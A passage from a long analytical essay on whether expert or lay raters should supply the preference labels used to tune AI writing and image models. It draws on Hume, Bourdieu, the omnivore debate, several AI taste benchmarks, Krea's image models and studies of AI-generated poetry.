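It also makes the judges' verdict a prediction, which can be wrong. The 2010 essay points out that this prediction works only if people are capable of similar pleasures. The more their capacities vary, the less a judge's enjoyment predicts anyone else's. Finer perception also doesn't always bring more enjoyment. Some women have four types of colour receptor instead of the usual three, and the essay suggests that they may see clashing patches where other people see an even colour. A trained ear or palate could have the same drawback.

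In *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, Kieran (2008) doubts that people can reliably know how an ideal version of themselves would respond to a work, partly because their character and life history affect what they appreciate. If he is right, a panel of strangers is an even weaker guide to what a particular reader would enjoy after training.

People may also lose something by acquiring the judges' taste. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, imagines a man called Oliver who loves Proust and Radiohead but is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic promises him access to all the beauty in the world. Oliver is tempted but fears losing his attachment to the works that matter most to him. Riggle thinks this fear is reasonable, and that love for one thing can rightly reduce the desire to look for others. The painter Charles Burchfield, for example, wrote that the countryside near his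 home was all the beauty he wished for.

Riggle objects to making the ideal critic a model for everyone's life. His objection has less force against asking trained judges to label poems, because Oliver loses nothing if a chatbot learns to write better sonnets, unless the same training stops it from writing what he likes.

On Levinson's account, an expert's label is a forecast of what a user could enjoy with practice, while a lay rater's label records what the rater enjoys now. The forecast matters most to users who intend to practise. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about such people, who are trying to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. She can't yet hear what is good about a symphony, so she has to rely partly on her teacher and on smaller incentives. She knows that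 her present reasons for listening fall short of the ones she hopes to have later. Callard calls such present reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value the person will understand better in future.

Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value she already grasps. A student who wants to know about opera only to impress her colleagues is ambitious in this sense. She has reason to learn what experts praise, but no particular reason to learn to enjoy opera.

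A student who wants to learn to appreciate classical music might still pick a pop song over a symphony. Her label would accurately reflect her current preference, but a developer who tuned a music tutor on labels like hers would train it to avoid the music she came to learn about. People who already have the taste she wants would be more useful raters. Their taste doesn't have to be the best in general, because she has chosen to learn it. This doesn't justify giving expert choices to everyone else, and a chatbot can usually find out whether a user wants to learn that taste by asking.

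### Professional writers as judges of AI

Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* ranks language models by having professional writers judge the models' writing. In a post on the method, Surge AI reports that the judges included screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. They made over 5,000 blind comparisons of two models' responses to the same prompt. They gave each response an overall score and rated it on eight narrower qualities, including creativity, coherence and humour.

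The judges' explanations give reasons that their choices alone would not reveal. For one prompt, two models wrote about the move from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A judge counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of one story and called it "excessive to the point of parody". Several judges compared the two stories, and all of them preferred the other one. EQ-Bench, a rival benchmark that uses a language model as its grader, chose the story with the excessive metaphors. Surge says this grader agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is worse than chance, though the wording suggests that 43% is the lowest of several figures.

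Expert reasons are not always so convincing. Another prompt asked for an understated story about a man who helps an elderly neighbour look for a cat that may not exist. The judge dismissed the losing story as generic, partly because it relied on "old ladies feeling lonely", but the winning story is also about a lonely old lady. The judge may still have chosen the better story, but this reason does not distinguish the two.

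Surge complains that visitors to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, which favours confident prose, neat formatting and punchy phrases. It says they can miss mistakes, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Hume had a similar worry about first readings. One of Surge's judges wrote that a surreal story made no sense at first, but that by the third paragraph "the mental fog began to clear". The judge ended up preferring the story, though someone who voted after the opening lines might not have.

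In August 2026 Claude Fable 5 led the ranking with a score of 1118, ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash on 1075. If Surge uses the usual chess-style scale, the judges would prefer Claude's response to Gemini's about 56% of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash's margin of error overlaps with those of all the other models from second place down to the three tied for twelfth, so the order of these models is uncertain. The ranking also covers business emails, advertisements and text messages, so it is only partly a test of acquired taste.

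The benchmark doesn't report how often its judges agreed, which it would need to do to apply Hume's standard. Without a statistic such as kappa, readers can't tell a joint verdict from an average of conflicting tastes. Surge chose judges who scored highly on its own platform for both writing and evaluating writing, but it doesn't explain how they earned those scores. If they earned them by agreeing with Surge's other experts, the selection of experts is again circular.

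Surge also sells expert labels, so it gains if developers distrust public votes, just as Prolific gains if they trust its broad panels. The post does not report giving the same pairs to lay raters. Its EQ-Bench comparison compares experts with a machine, so it provides no evidence about the public. The criticism of LMArena is plausible but untested.

LMArena's voters probably have less training than Surge's judges, and Surge says they also take less time. To separate the effects of training and time, Surge could show its pairs to lay readers, giving half of them a few seconds and the other half as long as the professionals took. If the slower group chose as the professionals did, developers could get much the same labels by paying lay readers to take their time.

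## The case that trained taste marks social class

A few extra minutes per comparison would cost a developer little, but a trained taste takes years of reading, concerts and museum visits, which cost much more and which some families can afford far more easily than others. In *Distinction* (1984; first published in France in 1979), Bourdieu argued that a taste for difficult art marks a person's social class, and that it does so more effectively because people mistake it for a natural gift. If he is right, Hume's good judges may agree largely because they had similar childhoods.

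### The French surveys

Bourdieu's main evidence is a questionnaire on tastes in music, painting, food, clothes and much else. He surveyed 692 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town in 1963, and further interviews in 1967–68 brought the total to 1,217. He included extra middle- and upper-class people to compare occupations within those classes, and left out farmers and farm workers because a trial run showed that the questions did not suit them. His percentages therefore describe groups within the sample, not France as a whole.

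For one question, the interviewer read out the titles of 16 pieces of music and asked who had composed each. Among people with at most a primary or basic vocational certificate, 67% could name no more than two of the composers, compared with 7% of those with a university degree or more.

People also chose their three favourites from a list of 16 pieces. Strauss's *Blue Danube* was a favourite of 65% of the working-class respondents with the least schooling and 17% of the upper-class respondents with an ordinary degree. For Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* the figures were 1% and about 30%. Unlike a blind tasting, the survey gave respondents the titles, so someone who wanted to seem cultivated could pick Bach without enjoying him. The answers are better evidence of what people thought they should like, or were willing to say they liked, than of what gave them pleasure.

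Bourdieu also asked a question that was harder to answer from reputation alone: whether a photographer would be likely to make a beautiful, interesting, meaningless or ugly picture of various subjects. Of the working-class respondents with the least schooling, 88% said a sunset over the sea would make a beautiful photograph and 5% said cabbages would. Among upper-class respondents with the most selective qualifications, the figures were 65% for the sunset and 27% for the cabbages.

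About half of the people with the least schooling thought a child's first communion would make a beautiful picture, compared with 7% of ordinary graduates, but the figure rose to about a quarter among the most highly qualified. Bourdieu argues that this last group was asserting that anything can make a beautiful photograph. They were free to like a popular subject because nobody would think they liked it naively.

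Bourdieu's interviewers showed people photographs, including one of an old woman's hands. A manual worker in Paris thought the woman had arthritis and felt sorry for her. An engineer found the picture very beautiful and was reminded of an old servant in Flaubert. Bourdieu thinks the worker was judging the woman's life, while the engineer was judging the picture as art. A preference label would record only whether each of them liked the picture.

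### How ease becomes capital

Schooling predicted people's answers best, and their father's occupation came second. The father's occupation still mattered among people with the same schooling, though more for some kinds of knowledge than for others:

| Schooling and father's class | Named at least 12 composers | Said they knew at least 12 of the works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baccalauréat (school-leaving exam), working-class father | 11% | 15% |
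| Baccalauréat, upper-class father | 19.5% | 33% |
| Degree or higher, working-class father | 32.5% | 26.5% |
| Degree or higher, upper-class father | 32.5% | 40% |

Graduates with upper-class and working-class fathers did equally well at naming composers, which is the kind of thing schools teach, but those with upper-class fathers were more likely to say they knew the music. Bourdieu thinks early contact at home gives people this confident familiarity, which sometimes exceeds their knowledge. The comparison is weak evidence because the percentages for graduates with working-class fathers are consistent with a group of only about 15 people, so 26.5% would be four of them.

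Bourdieu's explanation starts with what he calls distance from necessity. Children in families with enough money can spend years on activities with no practical use, and they get used to looking at a picture for its composition or style. Working-class respondents more often expected a picture to serve a purpose, such as informing people or showing them something beautiful. Manual workers almost always rejected an artistic photograph of pebbles, and one called it a waste of film.

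Difficult works also refer to other works, so the viewer has to know a kind of code. Children in cultured families pick up the code without being taught, from the books, instruments and conversation around them, and later forget that they learned it. Other children have to learn it later, at school, as a set of rules. Teachers and hosts find the early learner at ease and the late learner bookish, even if the late learner knows more.

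This ease is part of what Bourdieu calls cultural capital, the knowledge, habits and credentials that bring social standing. Parents pass it on to their children, and it helps them at school and in company. Because it looks like talent, other people reward it as merit. None of this requires planning or snobbery, since a critic who sincerely loves a difficult poem can still gain socially from it.

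People who lack cultural capital usually accept its authority. Almost all the farm workers in the trial run recognised the superiority of high culture, even though Bourdieu describes them as wholly excluded from it. Some manual workers called an artistic photograph beautiful but added that it was not their cup of tea. The wording of a labelling task therefore matters, because a lay rater asked which poem is better may give the answer she thinks an educated person would give, but might choose the other if asked which she would rather read.

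### Highbrows who like country music

Bourdieu's surveys are more than half a century old, and well-off people no longer seem to avoid popular culture. *Social hierarchy and popular culture* (2012), an essay on the sociologist Richard Peterson, describes his attempt to rank musical tastes by occupation. Only country and western followed the pattern an elite-versus-masses theory predicts, and mood music, big band and barbershop showed the opposite pattern. Peterson concluded that the real contrast was between "omnivores", who like many kinds of music, and "univores", who like few.

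Peterson and Kern (1996), in *Changing Highbrow Taste*, compared two American surveys, from 1982 and 1992, with 11,321 respondents in total. They defined a highbrow as someone who liked both classical music and opera and named one of them as a favourite. The 354 people who met this definition had about two more years of schooling than the rest and family incomes about $5,000 higher. They could not define high status by occupation because the 1992 survey did not cover it.

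In 1982 highbrows liked an average of 1.74 of five "lowbrow" genres (country, bluegrass, gospel, rock and blues), slightly fewer than the 1.80 that everyone else liked. By 1992 highbrows liked 2.23 and everyone else 2.07. The 1992 survey also had a longer list of 17 non-elite genres, of which highbrows liked 7.5 on average and others 4.8. The number of perfect snobs, who liked no popular music of any kind, fell from ten in 1982 to three in 1992.

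These findings count against a simple version of Bourdieu, in which the upper classes show their rank by despising what the lower classes enjoy, but they count less against his main argument. Peterson and Kern suggest that omnivores may still mark their status by how they like things. An omnivore may place a country song in the genre's history and compare its singer with earlier ones, while a devoted fan hears the song as being about her own life. The highly qualified people who approved of first-communion photographs in the 1960s were perhaps doing something similar.

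Omnivores say they enjoy both simple and demanding work, which seems to make them good candidates for Mill's panel, but someone who ticks "country" on a survey may still dislike most of the country songs that other people play. To check, a developer would have to give omnivores pairs of songs or stories from the popular genre and see whether they choose the same ones as its regular audience. De Vries and Reeves, in *What does it mean to be a cultural omnivore*, call the omnivore thesis the dominant academic theory of how taste varies with social position, though their subtitle refers to "conflicting visions" of what an omnivore is.

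Tak Wing Chan and John Goldthorpe, two sociologists at Oxford, made a different objection. They distinguish class (economic position) from status (social standing). In *Class and Status* (Chan and Goldthorpe, 2007), they report that people's economic security and prospects depend more on class, while cultural consumption depends more on status. CultureCase (2014), a research digest from King's College London, summarises their study of music in England, in which they found that status had a significant but not "overwhelmingly strong" effect on who was an omnivore.

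Bourdieu's defenders do not accept the separation of class and status. Flemmen, Jarness and Rosenlund, in *Class and status: on the misconstrual of the conceptual distinction*, argue that Chan and Goldthorpe define status badly. The dispute matters less for choosing raters than it does in sociology, because even if Chan and Goldthorpe are right, a panel of trained judges will still be socially lopsided, with too many people of high standing instead of too many with money. The modest size of the effect Chan and Goldthorpe found matters more, because it means many people's tastes do not match their social position.

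### What a credential selects

A developer who wants expert raters will probably start with credentials, such as a literature degree, a sommelier's certificate or a job as a critic. Credentials are easy to check, but choosing raters by them favors people who could afford the training. Of the 19 university teachers in Bourdieu's sample, about three-quarters had upper-class fathers and none had a working-class father. Of the 14 artists and writers, 83% came from upper-class families. Secondary-school teachers were more mixed, with 40% from upper-class families and 12.5% from working-class ones. The groups are tiny and the figures come from 1960s France, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for writers today. But they show how a panel can end up with a narrow range of class backgrounds even if the developer never asks about class.

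Hiding authors' names would not correct for class bias, because judges can still recognise the style they grew up with. Testing whether prospective judges can spot a line in a poem that has been deliberately made worse would help more, since a self-taught reader without credentials could pass.

Judges' explanations may help readers tell whether a preference reflects perception or class manners. Bourdieu quotes a description of Château Margaux that applies the same words, including "elegance", "distinction" and "delicacy", to both the wine and the house where it is made. A reader learns how a certain kind of person talks about wine, but very little about how the wine tastes. By contrast, the Surge judge who counted four metaphors in five sentences gave a reason that anyone can check against the story.

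### Whose ratings trained an image filter

Lay labels also have a social origin. The clearest example is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that predicts how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built it to pick attractive images from the 5.86 billion that LAION had gathered from the web.

About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5. They became the LAION-Aesthetics dataset, which Stability AI used to train the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. About 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, scored 6.5 or more, and researchers often use this top set to fine-tune image models. Developers now seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much newer generators rely on the same filter.

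Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings that Schuhmann used to three sources:

| Source of images | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | The site's members | 210 |
| AI-generated pictures, 2022 | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
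| Logos and other images with text, 2022 | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The members of the contest site were experienced amateur photographers, but nothing suggests most had any training in painting or art history. According to the notes accompanying the AI-generated pictures, the raters were mostly Western, educated and from rich countries, and their taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy".

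Schuhmann included each collection once, a choice he attributed to his own "subjective taste". He trained the predictor on an average score for each image, so one enthusiast's rating of an AI-generated picture could count for as much as the average of 210 votes on a photograph. About a third of the training images came from the enthusiasts' collection, in which the 50 most active raters gave 87% of the ratings.

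Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia that mainly covers modern Western painting.

Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours, and two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of them. No African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian work scored that high. On WikiArt, the predictor gave higher scores to realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits. It gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of city streets, but to only one of 762 Picassos and none of the 479 works by Dalí.

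Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in the museum scores, but the predictor's tendency to score flat, realistic pictures higher could explain much of the pattern. Greek and Roman art, which is as central to the Western tradition as anything in the museum, had the lowest median score of any department. In European sculpture and decorative arts, one object out of 37,709 scored above 6.5.

The low scores for Picasso are also weak evidence that the raters disliked his paintings. Most of them had rated photographs, so the predictor had to extrapolate from those ratings to cubist paintings. The predictor also relies on CLIP, an older model that turns images into numbers, which may be the source of some of the bias.

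The audit shows that a score with a neutral name came from a few particular groups, but it did not measure the raters' incomes or their parents' jobs, so it does not show which of Bourdieu's classes they belong to. The raters were mostly educated people with an expensive hobby or a technical interest, so their ratings do not represent the public's taste, even though their liking for landscapes might resemble the popular taste in Bourdieu's surveys.

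### Where a taste comes from and what it is worth

The main objection to Bourdieu is that the origin of a taste does not settle its value. Children whose parents pay for piano lessons usually play better than children who never had any, and their skill is real even though their parents paid for the lessons. Hume's good judges need practice and wide comparison, which take time and money. If Hume was right, surveys would find more good judges among the well-off, so Bourdieu's figures on class fit Hume's theory about as well as Bourdieu's own.

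One of Bourdieu's own examples, borrowed from the art historian E. H. Gombrich, supports the objection. Viewers who know Piet Mondrian's severe grids can see his *Broadway Boogie-Woogie* as relaxed and cheerful. If they thought it was by Gino Severini, who painted dance halls as brilliant chaos, the same picture would seem orderly. Someone who knows neither painter misses both contrasts. Learning the code lets people notice something about the painting, whatever it also does for their social standing.

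Gartman (2016), in *Culture as class symbolization or mass reification*, criticizes Bourdieu for reducing culture to class symbols that people use to compete for status. Parts of *Distinction* support this reading, but Bourdieu also wrote that people could accept his account without accepting aesthetic relativism. He thought it would be as wrong to reduce Kant's theory of beauty to Kant's social position as to ignore that position.

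Bourdieu's defenders do best to drop the claim that trained taste is empty and question how much the experts' agreement proves. Suppose 90% of literature graduates would praise a good poem in a difficult style. If only 30% would praise a bad one in the same style, a graduate's praise triples the odds that the poem is good. But if their education taught them to admire the style itself, and 90% would praise the bad poem too, their praise is no evidence that the poem is good. Asking more graduates would not help, because they had the same education.

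This reply is strong against a panel chosen only for its credentials, but much weaker against judges who have shown in blind tests that they notice what others miss. Agreement between trained judges from different backgrounds would also be stronger evidence than agreement between people who had the same teachers.

The argument that taste reflects a person's social group applies to lay raters too. Members of a photography site learn what wins contests there, and their agreement may reflect that habit. A developer who replaces critics with hobbyists because of the critics' class has exchanged one social group's taste for another's. Social background may matter less for other kinds of output. In Prolific's HUMAINE project, demographics explained only about 1% of how people judged chatbots, although many of those conversations had little to do with acquired taste.

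## The case against any single standard

Hume, Mill and the defenders of ordinary users all look for one group whose choices should set the standard. People who reject a single standard think this is a mistake, because neither the public nor the experts share a single taste. They want a model to keep several standards available and let each user or community choose among them.

The Lisbon wine tasting shows the appeal of this view. If everyone had to drink the same wine, the sweetened version would suit about 58% of the tasters. Serving the sweetened wine to the novices and the plain wine to the experienced drinkers would suit about 65%, only slightly more, because over a third of each group disagreed with its own majority. Letting each taster choose would suit everyone, at least for that one glass. A winemaker can't easily do this, but a model can write a rhymed poem for one user and a difficult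 one for the next with almost no extra work.

The view allows that some poems are better than others and that some people are better judges of them. It also allows a single standard wherever people can check the answer.

### Where professionals agree

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) tried to find the boundary between checkable quality and taste. They recruited 28 professionals from 13 countries through Contra, a network of freelance creatives, to judge AI work in five fields: advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages for websites, and desktop apps. Four models answered each prompt. The judges compared every pair of outputs without knowing which model had made each one. They then rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. They gave about 15,000 judgments across three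 stages of a project.

The judges tended to agree about technical faults, such as unreadable text, and about visual hierarchy, the order in which a design leads the eye. When the outputs were competent, the judges disagreed more about aesthetic direction and conceptual risk. One judge found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. The image's scores for visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4.

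For two of the fields, Hopkins and colleagues report how much the judges agreed at each stage. They use Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges rank the outputs identically and near 0 when a large group's rankings show no agreement.

| Stage | Advertising images | Landing pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First ideas | 0.345 | 0.484 |
| Mockups | 0.436 | 0.293 |
| Final refinements | 0.549 | 0.333 |

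If each W compares the rankings of a field's five judges, random rankings would average 0.2, so the lowest figures are not far above chance. Agreement on advertising images rose as the judges turned to details they could check. Typography came up in 3% of comments at the first stage and about 34% at the last. Agreement on landing pages was highest at the start, when Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons, and fell once all four models were producing acceptable pages.

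The paper also gives Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, for each model in each field and stage. The median of the 60 values is 0.14. Twelve are below zero and four are above 0.5.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the judges had different tastes. If four landing pages are about equally good, judges with identical tastes will still rank them differently by chance. This may well have happened here, because the four models' ratings did not differ significantly at either of the last two stages. Asking each judge to repeat some comparisons a week later would help, because judges with distinct tastes would mostly make the same choices again, while those who had been guessing would not.

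The same doubt applies to a larger study of marketing ideas. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 comparisons from 678 advertising creatives and found that the best language model beat the worst only about 61% of the time. The creatives may have had conflicting tastes, or the models may have been nearly equal.

Hopkins and her co-authors also say that judges agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about whether it looked good. That is plausible, but their tables break agreement down by model and stage instead of by question, so they don't show how large the difference is. At the last stage, scores for usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.82, which suggests that the judges didn't separate function from looks very sharply.

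The researchers conclude that developers should make models reliable where professionals agree and steerable where they don't. This seems sensible even if the extent of the disagreement is uncertain. But the researchers work at Contra, which says it connects creatives with "AI teams training models to understand taste". Commercial design is also only partly an acquired taste, since a landing page, unlike a poem, has a practical purpose.

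### Krea and the "AI look"

Krea, which offers image-generation tools, built a model around a chosen taste. In mid-2025 it released FLUX.1 Krea with the developer Black Forest Labs, aiming to avoid the waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and shine that people call the "AI look". The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) reproduces much of Krea's explanation. Krea blamed the look on developers' focus on correctness and their reliance on the same few automatic scorers, including LAION's. It also blamed tuning on everyone's preferences at once, and called mixing different aesthetic tastes "almost adversarial".

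Krea gave the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings, and argued that merging their labels gives a preference "not biased enough to make either party happy". Adding a third, glossy style shows how this could happen. Suppose each user picks her favourite style over the glossy one 80% of the time, but picks the glossy one over the other user's favourite 90% of the time. In the pooled labels, the glossy style beats each favourite 55% of the time. If a model makes all three styles equally often before tuning, then after tuning it will make glossy images, which are neither user's favourite, 58% of the time with β at 5 and 97% of the time with β at 20.

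In this example, pooling favours the glossy compromise only when people reject each other's style more consistently than they choose their own. If the 80% and 90% were swapped, the glossy style would lose to both favourites and tuning would make it rarer. Naming a style in the prompt would also remove much of the conflict, because the reward model can learn to score photographs and drawings differently. Krea's argument is therefore strongest for prompts that leave the style open.

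Krea accepted that large, varied sets of labels help with legible text, anatomy and following the prompt, but for aesthetics it wanted labels that followed one artistic direction. *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, an article summarising the company's account, describes annotators who knew the model's strengths and weaknesses well. Krea thought that fewer than a million examples were enough if the quality was high, and that deliberately overfitting a model to certain styles often worked better. It had tried public preference datasets and found they led to unexpected behaviour.

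The evidence that this worked is thin. The release announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, reports that the model beat earlier open models in human preference tests and matched the company's own FLUX1.1 [pro], but it gives no figures. Such tests normally pool people's votes, a method the model's makers themselves distrust. *The rise of opinionated models* describes a trial of three prompts in which one person, its writer, found OpenAI's images more accurate but liked Krea's better.

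Krea also changed several things at once. It started from a model that nobody had tuned for looks and hand-picked the images for the first round of fine-tuning. Either change could have reduced the AI look, regardless of who gave the labels. To isolate the effect of the raters, Krea would have to tune two copies of the same model, one on labels from a mixed crowd and the other on labels from annotators with a shared direction. Krea and Black Forest Labs both sell commercial licences for their models, so they gain if customers believe other companies' images all look alike.

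FLUX.1 Krea is a single standard too, since it replaces the average taste with one company's taste. It supports the case for several standards only if many such models exist or one model can offer many styles. Krea tried to offer many styles with its next model, Krea 2, released in May 2026. In the launch post, Krea (2026) complains that most image models tend to produce something "polished, safe, and nice".

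*Krea 2 Technical Report* describes how Lee, Millon and colleagues tried to keep more variety. While building the pretraining data, they used automatic quality scores only to remove extremely poor images, because an artist may blur a picture deliberately. Users can supply reference images, mix their styles and adjust how strongly each one counts. They can also choose how much tuning they get. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Medium* describes an extensively tuned version that gives consistent results, while its *Krea 2 Large* describes a bigger version with softer tuning and rawer, more flexible output.

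But the human labels still came entirely from inside the company, and Krea used its preference data to train one "general aesthetic" reward model. This is in tension with Krea's earlier argument against mixing tastes.

Lee and colleagues found that a prompt expander, a language model that turns a user's short request into a detailed description for the image model, can settle on a single "safe, high-reward house style". To prevent this, they added a reward for making the images in a group look different from one another. When they reduced the weight of that reward too far, the variety quickly collapsed. They give no figures, but the finding suggests that choosing raters with good taste isn't enough to preserve variety, because heavy tuning on any one score favours whatever scores best. However, the added reward measures only how different the images look, so a pointless variation can score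 as high as an interesting one.

### Fitting a model to one person

If people within every group disagree, a developer could try to learn each person's taste separately. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, tested this with 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men. Each person rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps and answered a language model's questions about their taste. For each person, a prediction system learned from the interview and 255 of the ratings, then predicted the other 45.

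On average it missed by 0.549 points, compared with 0.561 for a simpler system that learned from the person's ratings but had no interview. The interview and the extra analysis of what each photograph showed therefore added little overall, though they helped more with the photographs that people rated highest.

Other participants did worse than either system when they guessed 45 of a stranger's ratings after studying the other 255 and the interview notes. Abe and colleagues think the participants' own tastes probably interfered. Hume's judges would face a similar difficulty if a developer asked them to predict what a particular user would enjoy.

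The participants later rated photographs a second time. Their two ratings differed by more than half a point on average, which was more than the system's error. The researchers suggest that AI may capture what a person likes at a given moment better than that person's future self does.

Random variation alone could explain why a system predicts a person's rating better than the person's own second rating does. Suppose each rating combines a steady liking with random variation of the same typical size. Two ratings then differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as either differs from the steady liking, because both contain random variation. A system that had learned only the steady liking would predict the first rating with about 29% less error than the second rating would, without any information about how the person felt that day.

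The shifts still matter for personalisation, because they make a single label weak evidence of even one person's taste. A model tuned strongly on that label could keep reflecting a mood that has passed. Letting every Lisbon taster choose would also not have suited everyone for long, since some would probably have picked the other glass on another day.

How a developer should weight old labels depends on why the ratings shift. If the variation is random, the developer should average over a long history of labels. If the person's taste is changing, as it did in the experiments with bread and tea, old labels mislead and should count for less. Repeating the ratings at several intervals would help distinguish the two cases. Differences as large after an hour as after a month would suggest random variation, while differences that grow with time would suggest a changing taste.

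### Users who know only familiar work

A user can't ask for a style she has never come across. In Mill's terms, she knows only her own side of the question. Personalisation could make this worse, because a system that learned from her choices would show her fewer difficult poems and so give her fewer chances to acquire a taste for them. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk by Krea's Sangwu Lee, gives an average-looking person in the centre of the frame as an example of the familiar image that a reliable model tends to produce. Someone who sees only such pictures may not think to ask for anything else.

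A model can show her unfamiliar work without waiting for a request. Looking at four pictures takes a few seconds, but reading four short stories takes an evening. She may also never come to like most of the unfamiliar work, just as repeated tasting seldom made the students in Dalenberg and colleagues' study like a drink more. A developer would have to accept some poor ratings from users in exchange for the few lasting discoveries, and exclude those ratings from further tuning.

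Someone also has to decide which unfamiliar work to show. A measure of visual difference can't distinguish a neglected tradition from a random mess, but a person who knows the field often can. Trained judges would therefore still have a role in this system, suggesting what to try. The model must also be able to produce what they suggest. Tuning may already have weakened that ability, because some reward models give unconventional art lower scores.

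The objection is decisive against a system that only gives users more of what they already choose. It is much weaker against one that keeps offering alternatives, although whoever selects those alternatives has considerable influence.

### Setting a default

When a user asks for a poem about a goldfish without specifying a style, the model still has to write in one. Most users will probably accept what they get, so the default is effectively their standard. *The rise of opinionated models* predicts that only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals will steer an image model away from its usual look, and few people would rate 255 photographs first.

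Krea had to set defaults even in a model designed for variety. In training the prompt expander, Lee and his co-authors gave extra weight to visually rich and artistic images, and added a slight lean towards photography for requests that seemed to call for realism. They say they did not want to impose a house style, but Krea's staff were still deciding what a vague request means.

The model should ask a short question when the style matters and the request leaves it open, or show two contrasting versions when they are quick to compare. Picking a style at random each time would be worse, because the developer would still have to decide how often each style should come up, and someone who needs a poem for tomorrow's funeral doesn't want its style left to chance.

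Developers therefore can't avoid favouring some taste, but they can make the default easy to change. A poor default does little harm if the user can get an equally well-made poem of another kind with one click or one sentence, but she has little real choice if the model writes every other kind badly. Developers still have to decide whose labels to use for the default and how to combine labels from different groups. That decision depends partly on whether lay raters who choose the rhymed poem have understood the difficult one and like it less, or have misread it.

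## Do lay raters have different tastes or misread the work?

Two readers who choose a rhymed poem over a difficult one produce the same preference label, even if their reasons differ. One may understand the difficult poem and still prefer the rhymed one, which is a taste a model could reasonably serve. The other may take the difficult poem for nonsense, and might change her mind after a second reading or a short explanation.

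More time or help could improve lay raters' labels if many of them misread the work. If few do, help will change little, and a developer who uses expert labels instead is overruling the raters' actual tastes. A misreading matters here only if correcting it would change the rater's choice. Many people who misunderstand T. S. Eliot's poems on a first reading, for example, would still dislike them after a lecture on them.

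### Famous poets and ChatGPT

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the best-known experiments on this in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took five poems each by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and Dorothea Lasky, leaving out each poet's ten most popular poems on a poetry website. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed, for short poems "in the style of" each poet and kept the first five.

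In the first experiment, 1,634 Americans each saw ten poems, five by one of the poets and five imitations, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. The odds that they called a real poem human were about three-quarters of the odds for an imitation. They barely agreed with one another (kappa = 0.005). Most of them (90.4%) read poetry a few times a year or less, but the more experienced participants did no better. Having already seen some of the poems helped slightly.

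The 46.6% figure does not show that anyone misread a poem, because a reader can understand a poem perfectly and still be wrong about who wrote it.

The second experiment measured what people liked. Another 696 participants rated ten of the poems, five real and five by ChatGPT, on 14 qualities using seven-point scales. Porter and Machery told a third of them that people had written all the poems, told another third that an AI had, and told the rest nothing about authorship. On overall quality, ChatGPT's poems scored 1.05 points higher on average than the poets' own. The gap was largest for rhythm, at 1.17 points, and close to zero for originality. All five of ChatGPT's poems scored higher on overall quality than all five real ones, which would happen by chance one time in 252.

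Participants who thought an AI had written the poems rated them 0.81 points lower than participants who thought a person had written them. This bias matters less when raters compare two outputs they know are from models, because it applies equally to both.

### Difficulty taken for incoherence

Porter and Machery think the participants preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to follow. The imitation of Plath is plainly about sadness, and the imitation of Whitman about the beauty of nature. Eliot's poem in the second experiment was "The Boston Evening Transcript", a 1915 satire about a newspaper that no longer exists. It compares the paper's readers to a field of corn and mentions La Rochefoucauld, a seventeenth-century French moralist.

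On this account, participants mistook difficult poems for incoherent ones and concluded that a machine had written them. They also expected to like human poems more, so when they enjoyed a poem, they assumed a person had written it. The ratings support the claim about enjoyment, because human-written poems were no longer less likely than AI poems to be called human once Porter and Machery controlled for how highly participants had rated each poem.

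In comments on their guesses, participants used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about real poems and 29 times about imitations. Smithsonian Magazine quotes one participant who wrote of Eliot, in capitals, that "it didnt make sense to me or come from someone that has feelings". Comments like this are consistent with misreading, since Eliot's poems make sense to people who get the references.

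But the comments were optional, and 144 of them amount to less than 2% of the 8,170 guesses about real poems. They also come from the first experiment, while the ratings come from different people in the second. Neither experiment tested whether participants knew what a poem was about, so Porter and Machery can't show that the people who misunderstood a poem were the ones who rated it low.

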